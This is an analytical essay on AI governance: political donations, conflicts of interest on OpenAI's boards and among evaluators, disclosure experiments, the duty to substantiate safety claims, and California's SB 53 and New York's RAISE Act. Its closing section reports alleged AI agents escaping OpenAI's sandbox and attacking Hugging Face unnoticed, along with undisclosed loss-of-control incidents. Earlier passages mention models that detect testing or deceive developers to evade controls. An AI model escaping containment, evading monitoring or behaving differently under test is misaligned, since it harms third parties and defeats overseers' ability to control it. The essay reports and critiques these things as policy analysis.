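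Leading the Future came closer to contradicting itself. Transformer reports that it endorsed the RAISE Act, even though it had spent millions against Bores. The group might answer that it objected to what he would do in Congress, but the endorsement would probably have surprised voters who had watched its ads.

The Brockmans had promised the super PAC $50 million. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that in June Brockman told colleagues the couple had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The public learned of this only at the end of September. Until then, a legislator deciding whether to risk angering the super PAC had reason to think it might receive another $25 million.

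### Staff who gave to the other side

*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC meant partly to counter Leading the Future. Nearly all of it came from one research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who gave $200,000 and donated the same amount to a super PAC supporting Bores. Mission Local found that another 16 employees, a small share of OpenAI's workforce, gave Bores a combined $86,000 directly.

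These gifts lend some support to OpenAI's claim that its people act for themselves, since the company is unlikely to have wanted both sides to win. But the president's gifts still raise a concern that an engineer's do not. Legislators who receive help from Cerón Uribe have no reason to think that OpenAI wants something in return, but those who receive it from Brockman may have reason to, because he helps run the company. Bruce Freed, head of the Center for Political Accountability, told Fearn that boards should consider the reputational consequences when executives' personal politics overlap with the company's interests.

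Anthropic has the opposite problem. Mission Local reports that five Anthropic employees gave a combined $2.2 million to Public First's super PAC, on top of Amodei's $1 million. Because the company funds the same network, a legislator has even less chance of distinguishing the personal gifts from Anthropic's own campaign.

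## Conflicts of interest in AI companies and among those who judge them

Greg Brockman's investments raise a different problem from his political donations. Around the start of 2026, OpenAI signed a contract worth about $20 billion with the chipmaker Cerebras. Brockman, Sam Altman and the OpenAI director Adam D'Angelo all held personal stakes in Cerebras, according to the campaign website *OpenAI Report Card*. Anyone who helped decide on the contract while holding a stake in the supplier had a conflict of interest, even if OpenAI needed the chips and paid a fair price for them.

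### What makes something a conflict of interest

Medical ethics has a more precise definition of a conflict of interest than the general one. *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) defines it as circumstances that people reasonably believe create a substantial risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the judgement is supposed to serve, such as a patient's welfare. The secondary interest is usually legitimate in itself. It is often money, but it can also be promotion, reputation or a favour to a friend. Rules concentrate on money mainly because it is easier to measure.

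Suppose the developer with the flawed log-in code lets one engineer decide whether the flaw is serious enough to delay the next release. She owns $2 million of the company's shares, and a delay would probably lower their value. She has a conflict of interest as soon as she becomes responsible for the decision, even if she makes the same decision as an engineer without shares would.

The philosopher Michael Davis, in his *Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"*, explains that people who rely on an engineer need her to be independent as well as competent, and that a conflict of interest makes her less reliable than she would otherwise be. She might play down a flaw, or she might try so hard to be fair that she exaggerates it. She cannot simply correct for the bias, because she cannot tell which she is doing.

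A conflict of interest is therefore different from bias, corruption and the mere appearance of a conflict. The engineer is biased only if the shares shift her view, and a colleague with no shares may be biased by ordinary optimism. She is corrupt if she knows the model is dangerous and clears it for the money. Her conflict is a mere appearance if she sold the shares last year and the newspapers have not reported the sale. Davis describes an appearance as something that more information would dispel.

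Thompson warns against using the word "appearance" for anything else. People often say an official has only the appearance of a conflict, meaning that nobody has shown the money influenced him. But outsiders can almost never show that, because they would have to investigate his private motives in every decision, and the official may not know himself. For this reason the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* treats a finding of conflict as a judgement about the situation, not the person in it.

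The law takes a similar view of trustees and company directors, who may have to give up a profit even when they acted honestly. In *Fiduciary Duties, Conflict of Interest and Proper Exercise of Judgment*, Valsan (2016) argues that this strictness is justified because outside interests interfere with even honest people's judgement, and nobody can measure the effect well enough to correct it. Valsan rejects the reason judges often give, which is that strict rules deter dishonest people.

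A conflict of interest requires a duty to exercise judgement for others. An AI developer that sells subscriptions is openly acting for itself, so its wish to make money is not a conflict by itself. But the developer arguably takes on such a duty when it asks the public to rely on its own judgement that a model is safe enough to release.

Conflicts also differ in severity. Thompson considers a conflict worse when the secondary interest is large, the relationship is long and close, and the person has wide discretion. It is also worse when a bad decision would harm many people and no independent person reviews it. The engineer's conflict would be much milder if her $2 million were $2,000, or if someone without shares had to approve her decision.

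### OpenAI's two boards

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI's for-profit company, and almost the same people sit on both boards. As Foundation directors, they owe loyalty to its charitable mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, but on the company's board they also have to consider investors, and the company is preparing to sell shares to the public.

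OpenAI accepted limits on this arrangement in October 2025, when it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires company directors to consider only the mission, not investors' returns, when deciding safety and security issues. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can stop a model's release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on that board.

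A year later, *OpenAI Report Card* gives the company a poor mark for governance. By its count, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors are not also company directors, Kolter and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. It says that the memorandum required OpenAI to add one such director within a year, and that OpenAI did no more than this, just before the deadline.

The memorandum mostly supports this account. It requires that, within a year, at least one "current" Foundation director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. Read strictly, that could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, which Christiano was not. But the parallel condition in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) requires only that two directors, including Kolter, not be on the company's board. Christiano's appointment meets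 that condition, and it came about six weeks before the deadline, so "last minute" is a little harsh. The attorneys general allowed the two boards to overlap, and neither state required them to be mostly different.

The memorandum requires the company to give the Foundation whatever staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides if they disagree. The campaign site also says, incorrectly, that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly. The Foundation's power is strong, but mostly the same people would have to demand the staff and pay for them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has criticised the restructuring, found no public evidence in September that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company.

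OpenAI rejects the general criticism. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), written to California's attorney general before the final deal, said critics had "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. The best evidence in OpenAI's favour comes from Kolter, who testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its questions had held up others, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain called this encouraging, though the public does not know which models he meant or why the committee was worried. The coalition's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) had also called the final deal a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal.

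The rule that only the mission counts on safety is better than nothing, but it does less to change what directors want than what they ought to consider. A director who hopes for a successful stock market listing will still hope for it when the board discusses safety. The rule's effect also depends heavily on which decisions count as safety decisions. OpenAI has not published how it interprets the phrase, and a choice between launching in October and December could easily be classed as commercial.

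Even Kolter and Christiano face this problem. The Foundation plans to spend its stake in the company, worth close to $200 billion, on charity. Neither man would personally receive the money, but both help run the Foundation, which can do less good if the company's value falls. The National Academies would probably call this a conflict of obligation (a clash between two legitimate duties) rather than a conflict of interest, but it could still distort a decision about a dangerous model.

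By Thompson's standards, the directors who sit on both boards have a severe conflict of interest, even if all of them have behaved well. The sums are enormous, the relationship is permanent, the directors have wide discretion, and mistakes could harm people who have never used the product. Outside review comes mainly from two attorneys general who have many other duties.

Several OpenAI directors invest in or run companies that do business with it. According to the campaign site, Altman has more than $2 billion in about nine such companies. Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, also runs Sierra, one of OpenAI's business partners. David Vélez and Robin Vince, two banking executives who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the company's board decide who qualifies.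 The site calls the pattern "self-dealing", but these ties alone don't prove that. Proof would require knowing who negotiated each contract, who voted on it and whether the price was fair.

### Evaluators who depend on access

Outside evaluators test a developer's models or check its claims about them. An evaluator paid by the developer has an obvious conflict of interest, because it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh. An evaluator that takes no money may still depend on the developer for access, since outsiders need permission to test an unreleased model and the developer can give that permission to a friendlier evaluator next time.

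METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced models, shows how far an evaluator can reduce these conflicts. Its head, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it had not accepted payment from the leading developers for running evaluations. She said its rules then allowed some donations from the developers' staff, but not from senior decision-makers. METR now refuses all donations made or directed by these companies' employees. It promises to disclose in its reports any conflicts it could not remove.

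METR still gets free access and computing credits from developers, which it uses for its own research as well as for evaluations. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so losing one of them would hurt it less than if it worked with only one developer. The loss would still be serious, because METR's work is testing models.

Secrecy makes the dependence harder to judge. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that work should not be called an audit. METR still handles a lot of confidential information, which it sorts into six levels of sensitivity, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Some secrecy is needed to avoid helping attackers, but if a developer can veto publication, readers cannot know whether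 it has suppressed unfavourable results.

METR depends on Anthropic for access, but it still sharply criticized the company's risk report in October 2026. Other evaluators might not do the same. The outside auditors that six companies have promised the White House they will hire may find it harder to publish unwelcome findings, because they will presumably depend on those companies for fees as well as access.

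Evaluators funded by donors have another secondary interest that people who favour regulation tend to overlook. Many donors give to AI safety work because they think AI is dangerous, so an evaluator that kept finding little danger might struggle to raise money. The pressure is weaker when there are many donors and none has a say in the results, but the evaluator should still disclose who they are.

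### Researchers with industry money

Suppose a professor publishes a study finding that the 15-day reporting rule would do more harm than good. An AI developer gave her laboratory $500,000, and she owns shares in the company. Her shares are a more direct conflict than the grant, because their value depends on what regulators do. The grant may have more influence over time, since her students' salaries depend on its renewal.

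Her study may be correct, and other researchers can check her data. But research involves many small choices, such as which harms to count, and someone who hopes for a particular answer can make choices that favour it without being dishonest. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2024) surveyed economists and a representative sample of Americans, and found that a conflict lowers people's trust in a paper on average. It counts professional and ideological stakes as well as financial ones. By that standard, a researcher who has campaigned for a pause in AI development also has a stake in the results of her next study.

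Thompson observes that peer review is a better check on particular results than on the direction of research as a whole. Reviewers can catch a weak argument in the professor's paper, but they can't assess papers she never wrote. If developers fund many studies of how to test models and few of whether to build them, policymakers will have a lopsided picture even if every study is sound.

Some researchers refuse company funding, including the AI Now Institute, which has taken no corporate donations since 2022, according to Longterm Wiki. This removes one conflict of interest, but the institute is known for criticising the industry and still has its own reputation and supporters to consider.

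### Paul Christiano and the revolving door

Critics call the movement of people between government and industry the revolving door. These people take useful knowledge with them, but they may have gone easy on a company they hoped to join, or they may later use old friendships to influence former colleagues.

Christiano has moved between OpenAI and government in both directions. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, and later worked at the government body that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and safety committee. He remains a senior technical adviser at CAISI, where he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

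Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that AI companies hire senior officials to influence regulation. The Foundation in effect replied that it wanted an independent critic, describing Christiano as prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. That description is plausible. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports his view that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A company seeking a friendly lobbyist would be unlikely to choose him, and he joined a committee that can block OpenAI's products.

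His independence of mind doesn't remove the conflict, because the definition of a conflict doesn't depend on character. While he holds both posts, he owes the government impartial advice about an industry and helps to govern one of its largest companies. The recusal is broad, and federal law probably requires part of it, since the criminal statute on officials' conflicts also covers the financial interests of an organisation they serve as a director. But the recusal doesn't settle whether he can advise CAISI on standards that would apply to every developer. Nor does it address what he may have learned in government about rival companies' models.

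The Foundation disclosed both posts and the recusal when it announced the appointment, which is more than many companies do. It could also have said whether he holds any OpenAI equity from his earlier years there. The simplest solution would be for him to give up one of the posts. An adviser who is recused from all model evaluations can do only part of the work at an agency that evaluates models, so the government might not lose much if he left.

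### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure is the mildest and most common remedy for conflicts of interest. Experiments give good reason to doubt that telling a legislator about a professor's grant solves the problem, though people often assume it does.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment on how disclosing conflicts of interest affects advisers and the people they advise. Cain's doctoral thesis describes the design and results in detail. The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and made each one an adviser or an estimator. The estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from a few feet away. The advisers could examine each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator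 to read.

In one group, the advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, which gave them a conflict of interest. Only one of these two groups disclosed the conflict, in large bold type under the advice. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average result | No conflict | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
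|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the amount by which conflicted advisers exaggerated. The researchers suggest that advisers may feel free to exaggerate once they have given a warning (moral licensing), or may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect. The estimators discounted the advice more after disclosure, but the difference was not statistically significant and was too small to offset the extra exaggeration. Their average guess was almost exactly right, but individual guesses varied so much that the typical error grew.

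The coin jars were a flawed test because students tended to guess too low, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth by accident. A second experiment, with 261 participants, used the sale prices of real houses in Pittsburgh, which people estimated more accurately, and kept the same pairs together for four rounds. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $236,000, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested about $255,000.

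Later studies have mostly confirmed the effect on advisers. In an experiment with 97 pairs who estimated the number of dots on a grid, disclosure again led to more biased advice (Medical Xpress, 2014). Sunita Sah, a researcher at Cornell University, repeated the house-price experiment and got the same result for advisers. In her data alone, disclosure had little or no effect on the people they advised, but when she combined her data with those from the original study, those people earned less after disclosure.

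Other experiments have found that disclosure does no harm or even helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that several of these experiments made it unrealistically easy to catch a liar, because participants learned the true answer afterwards and could punish an adviser whose suggestion fell outside the possible range. Cain is defending his own finding, but the point applies well to AI, because if a paid expert says a reporting rule would slow research by a year, nobody may ever learn the right figure. The effect of disclosure also depends on the setting. Sah found in a separate series of studies that disclosure can reduce bias where advisers think the norm is to put clients first.

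Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which people chose between two lotteries and an adviser earned a reward if they took the worse one. The share who followed the bad advice rose from 52% to 81% when the adviser disclosed the reward, although people trusted the advice less. They felt awkward about implying that the adviser was biased, or about depriving the adviser of the reward. In another experiment, 84% followed the advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict, but only 52% did when someone else disclosed it.

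The experiments are small games with small stakes, mostly between strangers, but a legislator has staff, hears from people on the other side and has little reason to protect a professor's feelings. The experiments are still a good reason for a committee to publish witnesses' funding before a hearing rather than rely on witnesses to mention it.

### Recusal, divestment and separate institutions

Recusal takes the decision away from the person with the conflict. If Altman leaves the room while others decide whether OpenAI should buy power from Helion, a fusion company in which he has a large stake, he cannot vote for his own profit, but his colleagues still know whose company it is. Davis discusses a professor who sits on a committee that awards research grants and has applied for one herself. When she leaves the room, the other members still know that the next proposal is hers. She also has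 a reason to mark down the other applications, because they compete with hers for the same money.

Recusal works best for occasional decisions, so it is a poor remedy for a permanent conflict. Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. If they withdrew whenever the two organizations' interests might diverge, only two directors would be left to make the Foundation's most important decisions.

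Divestment removes the financial interest itself. The engineer could sell her shares, or move them to a blind trust, whose manager trades without telling her what she owns. This is harder in a private company, where staff may be able to sell only at certain times. A rule that forced safety staff to sell their shares might push the best of them into better-paid jobs. Even after a sale, the engineer's boss and friends would still want the model released, and her career could still benefit if it were.

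The Foundation could reduce its stake in the same way. The memorandum ties the Foundation's control of the company to a special class of shares, so it could in principle keep those, gradually sell the rest and diversify its investments. It would then have less reason to worry about the company's value, but would give up future gains it could have spent on charity.

The most demanding remedy is to give the judgement to a separate institution with its own leaders, staff and money. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for AI research and more technical expertise in government and civil society. At OpenAI, a separate institution would mean a Foundation board with few or no company directors, and a safety committee with its own engineers. For evaluators, it could mean a common fund that developers pay into but do not control, and a legal right of access so that companies could not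 shut evaluators out for a bad report.

A separate institution still has to get most of its information from the company it judges, and it may not know what to ask for. Its staff may hope to work for a developer. The institution can also develop interests of its own, such as an interest in finding dangers if that is its purpose.

### Whether strict rules would exclude the experts

People who oppose strict rules point out that very few people understand the most advanced models, and most of them work for a developer, used to work for one, hold its shares or receive its grants. A government that excluded all of them would get independent but wrong advice. Experts with conflicts of interest found many of the dangers that regulators now worry about.

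This is a serious objection to banning everyone with a conflict, but few people who study the subject propose such a ban. Thompson allows that the scientist who discovered a drug may have to help design its trial, because nobody else knows enough. He suggests degrees of exclusion, under which a researcher who holds the patent may advise on dosage but may not lead the trial. An AI developer's engineer could likewise explain to a safety committee how a model works, answer questions, and leave before the committee votes.

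Experts can also avoid some conflicts of interest. In the experiments reported in *Nothing to Declare*, disclosure did help when advisers could avoid the conflict. A researcher who knows that her university will publish her shareholdings may decide not to buy the shares. METR operates without developers' money, which suggests that the supply of independent experts depends partly on whether anyone else will pay them.

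Davis quotes a remark he attributes to Charles de Gaulle, that the cemeteries are full of indispensable men. Companies and governments tend to overestimate how badly they need a particular person. But strict rules do cause problems where only a handful of people can do the work, especially for small agencies that cannot match a developer's salaries. Such an agency may reasonably accept an adviser with a conflict for a limited time if it has looked for others, publishes what the conflict is, and has someone without a conflict make the decision. That person will sometimes know less than the adviser and will have to ask for reasons that a non-specialist can follow.

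## Claims that a system is safe

The public learns about the dangers of AI largely from companies that benefit when people feel reassured. If a developer announces that a model is safe, customers may use it less carefully and legislators may see less need to regulate it. The announcement can mislead them even if every word is true or the person who made it was sincere.

### Lies, half-truths and silence

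Suppose the developer whose model writes flawed log-in code publishes a web page about security while its engineers are still working on the fix. If the company says on that page that it knows of no serious flaws, it is lying, because it believes the claim is false and makes it to deceive readers.

The company could create the same belief with true statements. It might report on the page that the model passed 98% of its security tests, when nearly all the tests used short tasks and the hole appears only on long ones. It might add that outside experts examined the model before release, without mentioning that they had two days. Some philosophers consider misleading people less serious than lying to them, because the listeners draw the false conclusion themselves. That excuse is plausible between two negotiators who can question each other, but poor when the company chose its words to lead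 people to that conclusion and its audience includes a clinic's patients, who cannot ask it anything.

Omissions are harder to judge than false statements because no web page can list everything a company knows about a model. An omission is deceptive when the rest of the page gives readers good reason to expect the missing information. A company deceives readers if it describes nine small bugs under the heading "Known security issues" but leaves out a serious security hole. Leaving the hole out of a page of subscription prices isn't deceptive, although the company may still owe its customers a warning for other reasons.

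A company's web page might say that security is at the heart of everything the company builds. American courts would dismiss this as puffery, on the assumption that listeners know how to discount a sales pitch. That assumption is fair when a car dealer praises a car that the buyer can test-drive. It is less fair when a company with hundreds of specialists tells a legislator that its safeguards are "robust", because she may take the word for a technical judgement. A company can check its own language by asking what finding would make a statement false. If it can't think of one, it should make the statement more specific or leave it out.

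Finally, the chief executive may say in an interview that the model writes secure code, without first asking whether anyone has tested it. He doesn't mean to mislead anyone. He believes the claim because the engineers are good and no customer has complained.

The mathematician William Clifford described a similar case in his 1877 essay "The Ethics of Belief". A shipowner has doubts about an old ship, talks himself out of them, and lets it sail full of emigrants. When it sinks, he collects the insurance. Clifford held him responsible for the deaths, however sincere he was, because he had no right to think the ship safe on the evidence he had. He would have been just as guilty, Clifford said, if the ship had arrived. Few people accept Clifford's broader conclusion that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence, but his verdict on the shipowner doesn't depend on it, because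 the owner was deciding whether to put other people at risk.

The case of an executive who sincerely believes a safety claim matters in practice because outsiders can rarely prove what anyone at a company believed. They can more easily find out what evidence the company had on file when it made the claim.

### Claims that only the developer can check

Outsiders can test a released model, but they cannot check what happens inside the company, even something as simple as whether anyone was watching an experiment over a weekend. They can only trust or ignore a developer's claims about such things.

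Some economic theory suggests that sellers will voluntarily disclose how good their products are, but only if buyers know that the sellers have this information and could easily prove it. The best seller discloses first, and buyers then assume that the silent ones are worse. That gives the second-best seller a reason to disclose, then the third, until only the worst stays quiet. Economists call this unravelling. When an AI developer publishes nothing about long tasks, readers cannot tell whether it found a weakness or never tested them, so its silence does it little harm.

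If nobody else can check a developer's claim, the developer should do some of the checking its audience would otherwise do. It should state what it tested and what it left untested, in enough detail for an expert to notice the gaps. If publishing the details would help attackers, it can share the details with an outside evaluator and let the evaluator publish an opinion. It should also correct the claim when the evidence changes. Suppose a company's security page was accurate in March, but testers found a hole in April that made it false. If the company leaves the page up in May, it is deceiving people.

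### The argument for a duty of substantiation

Substantiation means having adequate evidence for a claim when you make it. American advertisers have had a legal duty to substantiate their claims since 1972, when the Federal Trade Commission ruled in a case about a Pfizer sunburn remedy that a company needs a reasonable basis for its product claims. To decide how much evidence is enough, the Commission considers factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would expect. If an advertisement mentions tests, the company must have tests that show what the advertisement implies.

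That duty protects consumers. A moral duty of substantiation would also cover what a developer tells legislators, journalists and the people its customers serve. The argument for it is as follows:

1. A developer that calls its model safe invites people to rely on the claim, by taking fewer precautions or by asking for less protection.
2. Anyone who invites others to rely on a claim about a serious danger should have adequate evidence for it, or make clear that it is a guess.
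3. People outside the company often cannot protect themselves by checking the claim, because the company holds the evidence.
4. The developer can collect more evidence or make a weaker claim, and either would usually cost it far less than misplaced reliance could cost others.
5. So a developer should not make a safety claim without having adequate evidence for it at the time.

The second premise is an ordinary one, since a man who tells a stranger that lake ice will hold her should have some reason to think so. The fourth is more open to dispute, because with present methods a developer may be unable to show that a very capable model is safe, however much it spends. The developer can still make a weaker claim, such as that it tested for a particular behaviour and found no sign of it, though the tests might have missed it.

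The main objection is that companies would say less. Cautious lawyers would advise developers not to mention safety at all, because a developer that never mentions it cannot make an unsupported claim about it. Companies already have some reason to think candour is risky. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states suing OpenAI cite the company's own recent admissions about a hacking incident. The public would lose some useful statements that rest on modest evidence, such as an engineer's remark that a new model behaves oddly when it is left alone.

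The duty of substantiation may need to be paired with a duty to report. A developer that has to publish certain test results and incidents, whatever they show, can't stay silent about them, and the duty of substantiation then applies only to what it claims about them. But a reporting duty covers only the subjects that somebody thought to list, and companies would still have a reason to keep quiet about everything else. It would help to accept weaker evidence for a warning than for a reassurance, though exaggerated warnings also do harm. Regulators could also be more lenient with a company that promptly admits a mistake than with one whose mistake they have to discover.

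### What 300 clean tests show

Different claims need different amounts of evidence, and test results often support less than people assume. Suppose the developer repairs its model, finds no insecure log-in code in 300 new tests, and wants to announce that the model is now safe to use.

If the repaired model still fails in a fraction *p* of real uses, and the tests are independent and representative of those uses, the chance that it passes all 300 is (1 − *p*)^300. For a failure rate of 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 0.049. A model that fails at least 1% of the time would therefore pass every test less than 5% of the time, so the tests support a failure rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. A rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 failures in a million uses.

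| True failure rate | Failures expected in a million uses | Chance of passing all 300 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 74% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 97% |

The 1% is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the repaired model may never fail. But the tests cannot distinguish it from a model that would put a hole in a thousand programs out of a million, which would also usually pass. As a rule of thumb, *n* tests without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a rate below one in a million, the developer would need about three million such tests.

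Real tests are usually less informative than this, because they are seldom fully independent or representative. If the 300 tests consist of 30 tasks, each worded ten ways, and the wording makes no difference, the developer has in effect run 30 tests. The upper limit then rises to about 9.5%, or 95,000 failures in a million uses. If all the tasks are short, the tests provide almost no evidence about long tasks, where the original hole appeared. Attackers choose their inputs to cause failures, so a failure rate measured on ordinary requests doesn't apply to them. A model that can detect testing may also behave differently in use.

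The 300 tests are still useful. The developer could truthfully announce that it ran 300 tests on 30 kinds of task, found no insecure log-in code, and would probably have missed a problem that occurs once in a thousand uses. This statement is less reassuring than "safe", but a clinic could use it to decide whether to have a person review the code.

Counting failures is less useful for assessing catastrophic risks, because nobody can run three million trials of whether a model would help someone release a biological weapon. A developer that claims the risk is very low needs other grounds, such as evidence that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, or that its safeguards would work even if the model tried to get around them.

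### The rules in California and New York

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, comes closest to a legal duty of this kind for severe risks. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the law bars developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk. The law defines frontier models by the very large amount of computing power used to train them. It also bars frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue from making such statements about whether they follow their published safety frameworks.

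The rule exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

The exception protects a false statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable. A chief executive who tells reporters that a model could not help anyone make a chemical weapon, without asking whether anyone had tested this, may be speaking in good faith but is probably not being reasonable, so the exception should not protect the company if the statement turns out to be false. When a claim is false, SB 53 therefore comes close to requiring that the company had evidence for it. The law does not clearly forbid a true claim for which the company had no evidence, unless the claim also misled people about how much evidence there was.

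The committee lists the good-faith exception among the changes legislators made to answer the bill's opponents. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's heaviest duties, and it is trivial for the largest developers. Losing the audits may matter more, because without them the state will usually need a whistleblower or an accident to discover that a statement was false. The law protects employees who assess or manage severe risks if they report violations, though an earlier draft would have protected contractors too.

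New York's RAISE Act is similar but has not yet taken effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compared the bill with California's law in autumn 2025, while it was awaiting the governor's decision. That version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it much closer to SB 53. The amended act drops the ban and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

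| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Banned, unless made in good faith and reasonable | Similar ban |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

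So in early December 2026, only California's rule is in force. The Midas Project, one of the groups that OpenAI subpoenaed, made an early accusation under it. In February, the group alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without following its own safety framework (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had classed the model as high-risk for cyberattacks, and the framework called for special safeguards on such models. OpenAI said that the framework required these safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, and that its wording had been ambiguous. A company that writes its own framework can benefit from such ambiguity, because a claim to have followed an unclear rule is hard to disprove.

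### What the rules leave uncovered

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes losses in share value and information available in a similar form elsewhere.

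The hole in the log-in code falls far below this threshold. SB 53 would not apply to a claim by the developer that its model had never written insecure code, even if thieves had already copied the records of 200,000 patients. Consumer law would protect the software firm that bought the subscription, but not the patients, who bought nothing from the developer. Most claims about whether chatbots are safe for children also fall outside SB 53.

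SB 53's reporting rules have similar gaps. A developer has to report a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get round its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer may therefore not have to report a model that escapes from a test and damages another company's computers. These gaps limit how far a reporting duty can stop developers from avoiding the subject of safety.

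Even when a developer reports an incident, the public may not learn much. Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. The office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. Developers also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Some of this secrecy is sensible for security reasons, but it leaves journalists with nothing to check a developer's claims about its unreleased models against, unless officials tell them that something is wrong.

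### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the company's claims about the safety of its experiments. In July, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had got out of OpenAI's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. No court has ruled on any of California's allegations.

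California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists assurances from OpenAI that he considers misleading. He alleges that the company told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in "sandboxes", isolated computer systems secure enough to stop the models from causing damage outside. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. He adds that, by the company's own account, it did not learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

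If that is right, it is hard to see how the oversight was constant. The other assurances may be easier for OpenAI to defend, because "robust" and "secure" are vague enough that its lawyers could call them puffery. The exact wording will matter, since a statement about how OpenAI monitors ChatGPT, for instance, would not be a claim about its research experiments. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, says California also alleges that OpenAI failed to run the continuous monitoring called for in its own safety framework. That failure would be easier to prove than a general failure of care, because a court could compare the framework with OpenAI's records.

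California also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state further alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

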